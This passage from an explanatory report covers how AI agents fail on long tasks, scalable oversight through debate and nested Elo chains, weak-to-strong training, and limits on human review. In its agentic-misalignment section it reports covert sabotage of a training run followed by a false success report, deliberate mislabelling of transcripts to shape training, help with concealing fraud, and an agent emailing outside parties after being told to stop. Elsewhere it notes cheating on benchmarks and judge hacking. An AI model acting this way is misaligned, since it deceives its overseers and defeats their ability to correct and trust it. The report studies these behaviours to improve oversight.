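Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, an AI is as likely to succeed in four out of four runs of a task as in one run of a task four times as long with the same failure rate. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should therefore be four times shorter than the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this implies that the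 risk of failure rises during a task and is about twice as high in the second half as in the first.

That result also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with two open models on a task whose steps could each be checked. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the longer and shorter tasks shared. The longer lists of data in the prompt caused most of this effect in one model and about half in the other. So an agent may do the start of a job worse because the whole job is larger. If this holds for real work, the logistics AI could get better results from an agent by giving it only the records it needs for the next step.

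### How far the 27 hours can be trusted

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their exact values. METR estimates how long tasks take humans from a limited number of attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how errors in those estimates would affect the results. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

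Cheating creates a larger uncertainty about how long a task an agent can handle. According to Metavert, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. In an earlier METR review of tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. When an agent seems to handle longer tasks, part of the improvement may come from finding more ways around the checks.

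The results also may not carry over to work without a clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the estimates were extrapolated from a different capability index, not measured directly. Still, a factor of 30 is too large for a company to ignore when deciding how long to leave an AI unsupervised.

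### Random and consistent errors

A time horizon measures how often an agent fails, but not whether it fails the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this by running models many times on the same question. They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

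$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

It is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way and 1 if the errors have no consistent direction. Suppose a delivery takes 60 minutes, and four AIs each estimate the time on four separate attempts.

| AI | Estimates (minutes) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
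| B | 50, 70, 50, 70 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 62, 74, 62, 74 | 64 | 36 | 100 | 0.36 |
| D | 58, 66, 58, 66 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0.80 |

A, B and C are equally inaccurate on average. D is much more accurate than C but has higher error-incoherence, because most of its small remaining error is random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety-relevant behaviour, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities. For software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests the repaired program passed. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so the researchers measured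 only how much the answers varied.

For every type of task, models were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same question into those that took more steps than the median and those that took fewer. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks got better at aiming for the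 right point faster than they got better at following a steady path to it.

Averaging several attempts reduced the random part of the error. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. If AI C averaged four independent estimates, its variance would drop from 36 to 9 and its total error from 100 to 73. No number of attempts could bring the error below 64, the part due to bias. The method also works only for answers that can be averaged, such as estimates of a delivery time, and not for choices such as which road a truck should take.

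In their summary for a wider audience, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine a nuclear power plant melting down because the AI that intended to run it got distracted reading French poetry.

### What the criticisms leave standing

Critics object that error-incoherence is much narrower than the everyday word "incoherence", which suggests confused or aimless behaviour. If each run either succeeds or fails, and an agent fails in a share $f$ of its runs, its squared bias is $f^2$ and its variance is $f(1-f)$, so its error-incoherence is $1-f$. An agent that deliberately sabotages one run in 20 would therefore score 0.95, although every act of sabotage followed a plan. A high score shows that the agent doesn't fail every time, but it is little evidence of whether the agent had a purpose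 when it did.

Another criticism is that models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result just as well as length does. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and largely address it by comparing attempts at the same question. But an attempt may run long because the model has become stuck or unsure. When the researchers directly increased the amount of reasoning by giving models a larger budget for it, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt therefore looks like a warning sign, but the evidence doesn't show that more reasoning makes errors more random.

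Critics also say the measure doesn't distinguish between different kinds of failure. A model may give varying answers because it is guessing, makes slips, or switches between goals. It may give the same wrong answer repeatedly because it has learned a false fact or because it pursues a goal its user doesn't share. For example, the tasks GPT-5 never completed would count as pure bias, though most likely it couldn't do them.

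Despite these criticisms, the failures of these mid-2025 models did vary more on harder questions and in longer attempts. The broader claim about industrial accidents is much weaker, because most of the tasks had clear right answers and the models had little to gain by giving a wrong one. Hägele and colleagues themselves warn that when training rewards the wrong goal, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. To find out whether models misbehave with a purpose, researchers need to test them in situations where the models have an incentive to misbehave.

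### Misbehaviour with a direction

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) created such situations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* by placing models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in simulated jobs. They looked for serious failures of the upper link and describe four: covertly sabotaging work, helping a user commit fraud, mislabelling another model's behaviour, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

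In the sabotage scenario, an agent at an AI company has to run an experiment that removes a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this could take away the model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the team would just restart the job if it cancelled it, so it planted a file of zeros where the program would load it instead of the approved data. The training ran normally but changed nothing. Gemini then reported that the run had completed successfully, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data.

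In the fraud scenario, the founder of a failing company has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide it from investors. Lynch and colleagues counted how often agents altered company records to conceal evidence. In the labelling test, a model reads a transcript in which another model refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, and must say whether that model complied. The correct label is always "non-compliant", but the prompt adds that developers will use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way.

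The table shows results for seven models, with 20 runs per model in the first two scenarios and 90 labels per model in the third.

| Model | Covert sabotage | Altered records | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62.2% |
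| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82.2% |

No model did worst on every test. In the sabotage and labelling tests, Sonnet 4.6 never altered the records but gave the wrong label in most cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern. Many models also interfered with the experiment openly. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 11. They placed holds or changed files without permission and told the team.

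The labelling test gives the best evidence that some of these errors serve a purpose, because Lynch and colleagues changed the consequences of a label without changing the transcript. When they told the models that developers would instead train against the "compliant" label, Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, and Claude Mythos Preview's fell from 85.6% to 16.7%. The rate of careless errors wouldn't depend on how developers used the label. In some of their written reasoning, the models also acknowledged the refusal and said they were choosing the false label to protect behaviour they approved of.

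These rates don't predict how often such failures happen in real use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models. The labelling transcripts all showed a Claude model refusing for reasons that other Claude models probably share, which may explain much of the difference between developers. Gemini's output also mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. The study shows that recent models can misbehave consistently when they have a motive, but it didn't compare shorter and longer versions of the same job, so it doesn't show whether this becomes more common as tasks grow.

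### Why the remedies differ

Repetition and frequent checks work well against random failures. Suppose the logistics AI has a 27-hour job and fails at random in 2.5% of its hours, so it has an even chance of finishing. If the company checks the work after every hour, catches nine failures in ten, and has the AI redo that hour correctly, its chance rises to about 93%. A majority vote can also help when the task is a decision. If each attempt is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five attempts is wrong only 6% of the time.

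Neither method helps if the AI makes the same mistake every time. An AI that misunderstands a customs rule will misunderstand it again when it redoes the hour, and all five votes will agree. The company has to change the AI's training, instructions or permissions, or use a checker that doesn't share the mistake. Such a change can be very effective. When Lynch and colleagues stated explicitly that a refusal counts as non-compliance even if the reasons are ethical, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. Most of its other responses then contained no valid label, usually because it declined to give one. An open refusal is much safer than a false answer for the people relying on the labels.

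As an AI's scope grows, random failures add up over more runs, while a consistent failure can affect every agent that meets the same situation. Testing may miss a rare random failure, but a consistent one is easier to reproduce if the test includes the situation that triggers it. Running the same task repeatedly shows how much the outcome varies, and changing what the AI stands to gain or lose, as in the labelling test, can reveal whether its errors tend to favor a particular outcome.

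Some failures need both kinds of remedy. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder hide the payment in some runs. In another run, it sent confidential details to the company's lawyer and warned investors from the founder's laptop, although he had told it to stop. It should have refused to continue in either case. A vote between these two responses could still choose a wrong one, and nobody can recall the messages once they are sent. The company would need to correct what the agent treats as acceptable and also require approval before it sends anything. Approval protects the company only if the approver can tell what the agent has done. When Gemini reported a successful run, its report gave the project lead no sign that anything was wrong.

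## Can a weaker overseer check a stronger system?

An approver is often less capable than the AI whose work they approve. A dispatcher at the delivery company couldn't plan a day's routes for 300 trucks herself, but she may have to decide whether the AI's plan is sound. Researchers call supervising a more capable system *scalable oversight*. It mainly concerns the upper link, where the supervisor is a person or an AI that people trust. The same methods could apply to the lower link if the AI in charge had to check agents more capable than itself.

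### Why checking can be easier than doing

Some tasks take far longer to do than to check. A Sudoku puzzle, one of the examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm that a finished grid follows the rules. Similarly, the dispatcher can check that every parcel in the plan is on a truck and no truck is overloaded.

Other tasks are harder to check than to do. A commenter on the essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* grants that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. A defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But once someone claims to have found a flaw, the claim is usually easy to check. The dispatcher might never notice that one of 10,000 planned trips crosses a closed bridge, but if another AI points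 to that trip, she can check whether the bridge is closed with a phone call.

### Three proposals from 2018

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei based *debate* on this idea in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which one is right. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the halfway result. If they disagree there, the error is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. After 20 halvings, one step remains, which the judge can check with a calculator.

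The 2018 paper proved that if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that if a circuit with $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

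Such theorems cover the hardest cases of a problem and assume that debaters make no mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases, and that the theory should deal with what an AI can learn.

The other two proposals divide the work of checking. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has an AI answer each, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI on the combined answers, and the new AI helps with harder questions. In *recursive reward modelling*, AI assistants help a person evaluate a stronger AI's work, and developers use the evaluations to train the stronger AI, which can then help evaluate the next one.

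Both methods need tasks that can be divided, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that some tasks don't divide cleanly and that parts can lose their context. For example, one assistant might approve a six-hour route and another might approve the truck, even though the truck will carry vaccines and has no cooling. Researchers still don't know which tasks divide well enough.

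### What debate does for a weaker judge

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. An overseer who hears only from the AI under review may therefore do worse as that AI improves.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether judges are more accurate when an AI has to argue against an opponent. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known topics in science and technology. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy, in which the AI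 has no opponent, brought no gain. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. With only two answers to choose from, though, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain that drop.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a reason for such differences. In the study, one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. Every critic was better at checking than at solving, but debate helped in only three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims for itself.

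In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge tended to summarise what it had read. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%. Debate could still help a judge that was weak at the task. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, but a critic raised its score as a judge by 14 points. Rebuttals after the first critique changed almost nothing. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a company could run the same test on its own checker before relying on it.

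Developers also want to use judges during training, when the AI has many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the judge's ratings went up while the answers got worse. With one, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. Debate thus recovered

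$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

of the difference. Holding the peak matters more than raising it by two points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate nearly made up for this. They also had to limit the critic's word count because otherwise it soon won almost every debate. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Maths problems have clear right answers, which a dispute over how to treat customers may not.

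Debate between AI advisers may not suit every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% compared with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

### A model of nested oversight

If each overseer can check a somewhat stronger system, a chain of overseers might be able to check a much stronger one. In *nested oversight*, people use a model they trust to check a stronger model, which becomes the next checker if it passes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

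They treat each check as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system that tries to defeat oversight, called Houdini. Both have an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

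These ratings measure skill at one game. To link them to a model's general ability $g$, Engels and colleagues use a line with two plateaus:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\[2pt] E_1+m\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\[2pt] E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2.\end{cases}$$

A player with general ability below $g_1$ is too weak for a little more ability to improve its skill at the game, like a toddler playing chess. A player above $g_2$ can't improve any further, like an expert at noughts and crosses. Between these thresholds, each point of general ability adds $m$ points of skill. Every game has one such line for Guards, with slope $m_G$, and one for Houdinis, with slope $m_H$.

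For the chain, let $\Delta$ be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. Let $D$ be the domain gap, which is how far the final Houdini's skill at evading oversight exceeds the first Guard's skill at overseeing. The chain covers $\Delta$ in $n$ equal steps. If the first Guard's rating is set to 0, the ratings in step $j$ are

$$G_j=(j-1)\,\frac{m_G\Delta}{n},\qquad H_j=D-m_H\Delta+j\,\frac{m_H\Delta}{n}.$$

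Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain does is

$$P(n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}.$$

Suppose both slopes are 1, the general gap is 500 points and the domain gap is 300. With one step, the Guard is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, it first faces a model 250 points above it in general ability. This model is 250 points worse at evading than the final system, so the Guard is 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time. If the model passes, it becomes the Guard and faces the final system, again 50 points behind. The chance of winning both games is $0.43^2$, or about 18%. With three steps, the chance of winning each game is 55%, and the chance of winning all three is 16%.

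More steps help at first because each check becomes easier. In this example, a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, which gives it a 76% chance of winning. No check can succeed more often than that, however small the steps, and every added step is another chance to fail. The table shows how the result depends on this advantage, with the general gap still at 500 points.

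| Steps | Chain succeeds, no advantage | Chain succeeds, 200-point advantage | Chain succeeds, 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 18.4% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 16.4% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13.5% | 47.4% |

If the overseer has no advantage over a system of equal ability, using a chain makes oversight worse. As that advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches $\Delta\ln(10)/400$, where $\Delta$ is the ability gap in points. This is about 3 steps for a gap of 500 points and 9 for a gap of 1,500.

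The product resembles Williamson's formula for control loss, in which every added level reduces control. But adding a level to a chain of overseers can help, because it leaves a smaller gap for each of the other levels to cover.

### Four games

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent through discussion and votes. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and chooses an answer. In Backdoor Code, one model adds a hidden malicious function to a program and another inspects the code. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome.

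The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds, with the best number of steps, when the overseen system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Chance of success | What happens as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
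| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay about the same |

Debate has a real advantage because its two debaters work against each other. If both get better at arguing, neither gains, while a more capable judge still judges better. But a judge who picks at random wins half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% figure is therefore barely better than guessing, and much of debate's lead comes from the judge having only two answers to choose from.

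In Backdoor Code, stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect, so the attackers' rising skill in this game is mostly skill at programming. In all four games, the overseer's estimated chance of success generally falls as the gap widens beyond 400 points.

### How much the percentages can tell a company

The tested models spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations that depend on the fitted lines continuing without a plateau. If overseers stopped improving before the systems they check, the chances of successful oversight would be lower.

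Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. A model can gain points by being pleasant to read. The researchers call the ratings reasonably reliable but imperfect. The games are also simplified. The researchers instructed models to deceive, and an AI that role-plays an escape might not be able to carry out a real one.

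The researchers didn't run a chain of overseers. They measured single games and multiplied the chances, which assumes that the steps are independent. If two checks tend to succeed in the same cases, a two-step chain with a 43% chance at each step could succeed up to 43% of the time instead of 18%. If the first check passes a model with a subtle flaw that makes it a worse overseer, the chain would do worse than 18%. Winning a game also doesn't make the loser trustworthy. A Guard that finds a backdoor in a program has good reason to reject the model that wrote it, but then has no stronger model to use as the next overseer.

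Some evidence suggests that AI judges' errors are strongly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated judgements by the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, five judgements carry about as much information as one. Combining models from different developers still didn't make the errors independent. However, these judges all assessed the same answers. In a chain of overseers, each step checks a different model, so the errors may be less correlated.

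Even a reliable chain of oversight would have to succeed more than once. Engels and colleagues point out that if each new generation of AI needs its own round of oversight, and each round fails with probability $q$, the chance of keeping control halves after $\ln(0.5)/\ln(1-q)$ rounds. At a 10% failure rate, that is between six and seven rounds.

Newer experiments also raise doubts about the Elo formula's assumption that only the gap between the two ratings matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems, using other AIs to judge their answers. How thoroughly a model came to fool its judge depended more clearly on the judge's skill at recognising correct answers than on the judge's lead over the model. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. The study covers only 12 combinations, too few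 to separate the two explanations formally, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they graded.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) also found that a judge's own ability matters. It studied solutions to science problems that take shortcuts around the analysis the problems are meant to test, even if every step is correct. AI judges missed these shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. In Elasky and colleagues' study, however, the judge benefited from a critic more capable than itself. A large gap in ability is dangerous when the stronger system works against the overseer, but it can be useful when another strong system has a reason to expose the first one's mistakes.

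### Learning from a weaker teacher

Some researchers have tested whether a weak model can train a strong one, which is known as *weak-to-strong supervision*. The strong model learns from the weak one's answers, mistakes included. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the method at OpenAI in 2023. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a model at the level of GPT-4 learned from one at the level of GPT-2 and ended up much better than its teacher. The usual measure is

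$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{strong model's best}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 80%, and the same strong model would score 90% if trained on correct answers, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap between 60% and 90%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to improve this figure for two small open models. Two researchers spent seven days adapting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, but it brought no significant gain when Anthropic tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. Some copies also cheated, including one that skipped the weak teacher altogether, and Anthropic noticed and disqualified the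 cheating.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a chain of models in which each student became the next teacher. The first teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 6.9% of a set of chess puzzles. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity which of its answers were right, and kept only the answers the network rated most likely to be right, about 95% of which were correct. At the end of the chain, a model with 14 billion parameters solved 48.2% of the puzzles. The same model solved 44.1% when it learned directly from the first teacher and 40.0% when it learned from the same number of puzzles with official solutions.

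Here the gains accumulated from step to step, whereas in the model by Engels and colleagues the risks accumulate, probably mainly because none of the students here was trying to deceive its teacher. The researchers also needed puzzles with known solutions to train the filter, so the chain had an outside source of truth. A company checking whether its AI negotiates honestly with carriers may have no such source.

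The method is also sensitive to distribution shift, which becomes a problem as an AI's scope grows. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training often left the strong model performing worse than its weak supervisors in unfamiliar conditions. Their own method, which learns which of several supervisors to rely on, did over 30% better than other methods. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter still worked on new question sets of the same kind, but it did worse when the type of task changed.

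### A gap in ability is not a gap in scope

All these experiments vary the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it checks, but scope can grow while that gap stays the same. The logistics AI could be the same model as its checker and still direct 300 agents whose work the checker has to follow. Conversely, an AI that recommends when to open a dam may be far more capable than the engineer on duty, but the engineer can spend an hour checking its one decision.

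OpenAI's code review system has no gap in ability between the overseer and the system it checks, since the same Codex model writes code and reviews all proposed changes to the company's internal software (Trębacz, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive, though this doesn't show how many faults the reviewer missed. The reviewer did much better when it could see the whole code base instead of only the changed lines. For the overseer of a logistics AI, the equivalent would be access to every contract, route and message, and there are more of these with each agent added.

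A larger scope also means more checks. In the worked example, a Guard wins 76% of its games against a Houdini of equal general ability. That Guard would win ten independent games in a row only 6% of the time.

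## How many AI agents can a person supervise?

Even an overseer who judged every action correctly would run out of time. If each of the logistics AI's 300 agents asks for approval ten times an hour, the dispatcher gets 3,000 requests an hour and has 1.2 seconds for each. The volume of work therefore limits the upper link wherever people do the checking.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers studied this problem when they wanted one operator to run several robots. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots a person can operate at once the *fan-out*. Let $T$ be the time a robot can work acceptably on its own, and $R$ the attention it then needs. Each robot takes up a share $R/(T+R)$ of the operator's time, so the operator can handle

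$$N=\frac{T+R}{R}=\frac{T}{R}+1.$$

When AI agents work alone for longer, one person can supervise more of them only if review time grows by a smaller factor than working time. An agent that runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of review takes up a seventh of a person's time, so one person can supervise seven. An agent that runs for 27 hours and then needs 3 hours of review takes up a tenth, so one person can supervise ten. The second agent works alone 54 times as long, but the number per person rises by less than half because each review takes 36 times as long. If that review took 4.5 hours, one person could supervise only seven such agents, and if it took six hours, the number would drop to 5.5.

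The 27 hours in this example are clock time, whereas METR's time horizons measure hours of human work. An agent might do 27 hours of human work in three hours. If the review still takes three hours, one person can supervise only two such agents. As agents get faster, one person can supervise fewer of them unless review speeds up too.

The formula also assumes that someone is always on duty. An employee who works eight hours a day can keep only about three of the 27-hour agents running around the clock.

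Switching between agents also takes time, because the supervisor has to work out what each one was doing. If this takes $C$ minutes, the formula becomes $N=T/(R+C)+1$. With five minutes of catching up, a person can supervise four half-hour agents instead of seven. Olsen and Goodrich expected this time to rise with the number of robots and thought it was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Suppose catching up takes one minute for every agent the person supervises. One person can then handle about four agents that run for 30 minutes, or about 16 that run for 300 minutes. If catching up took no time, one person could handle 61 of the 300-minute agents.

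Software can choose which agent the supervisor looks at next, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement, so in a windstorm it shows the guard trees.

Agents also have to wait, because they don't finish at evenly spaced times. In a standard queueing model where run times and review times vary randomly around 30 and 5 minutes, a person with seven agents is busy only 81% of the time, yet an agent waits eight minutes on average before its review starts. On average, fewer than five of the seven are working, instead of the six that the formula implies. The company can add agents to keep the supervisor busier, but each agent then waits longer.

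### What people do with approval requests

All these figures assume that the supervisor reviews the work. Coding agents provide the best evidence on whether supervisors do, because these agents often ask for permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of such requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

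In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for an automatic alternative, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Low stakes could explain why the rate was low throughout, but not why it fell. Tiredness or habit could explain the fall, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the hastier ones.

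If reviewers tire, asking them for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. When the reviewer saw all of 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a filter passed on only the riskiest 64% of actions, this fell to 42%. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. The simulation involved no people, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue. The assumption that fresh reviewers are perfect also looks far too generous, since about five in six of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

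People who carefully check what an agent produces may still approve its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, such as going online or reading files with passwords. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. A deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code, so a later code review could miss it.

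Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security incident or a risky practice involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavier use of agents could make developers more likely both to know of such problems and to skip close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without looking. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Still, a company shouldn't assume that its people will review agents' work more closely when they delegate more.

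Experienced supervisors look somewhat better in usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which may be a sensible use of limited attention. The data doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments or how often they miss something.

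### Why the record is hard to read

A supervisor who does look closely may find too much to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of five agents that had to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If such a team runs for half an hour, a person who reads everything can supervise only one team at a time.

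Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a serious fault. Passi and Singh did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result passed. The researchers noticed the error only when they retraced the agent's steps.

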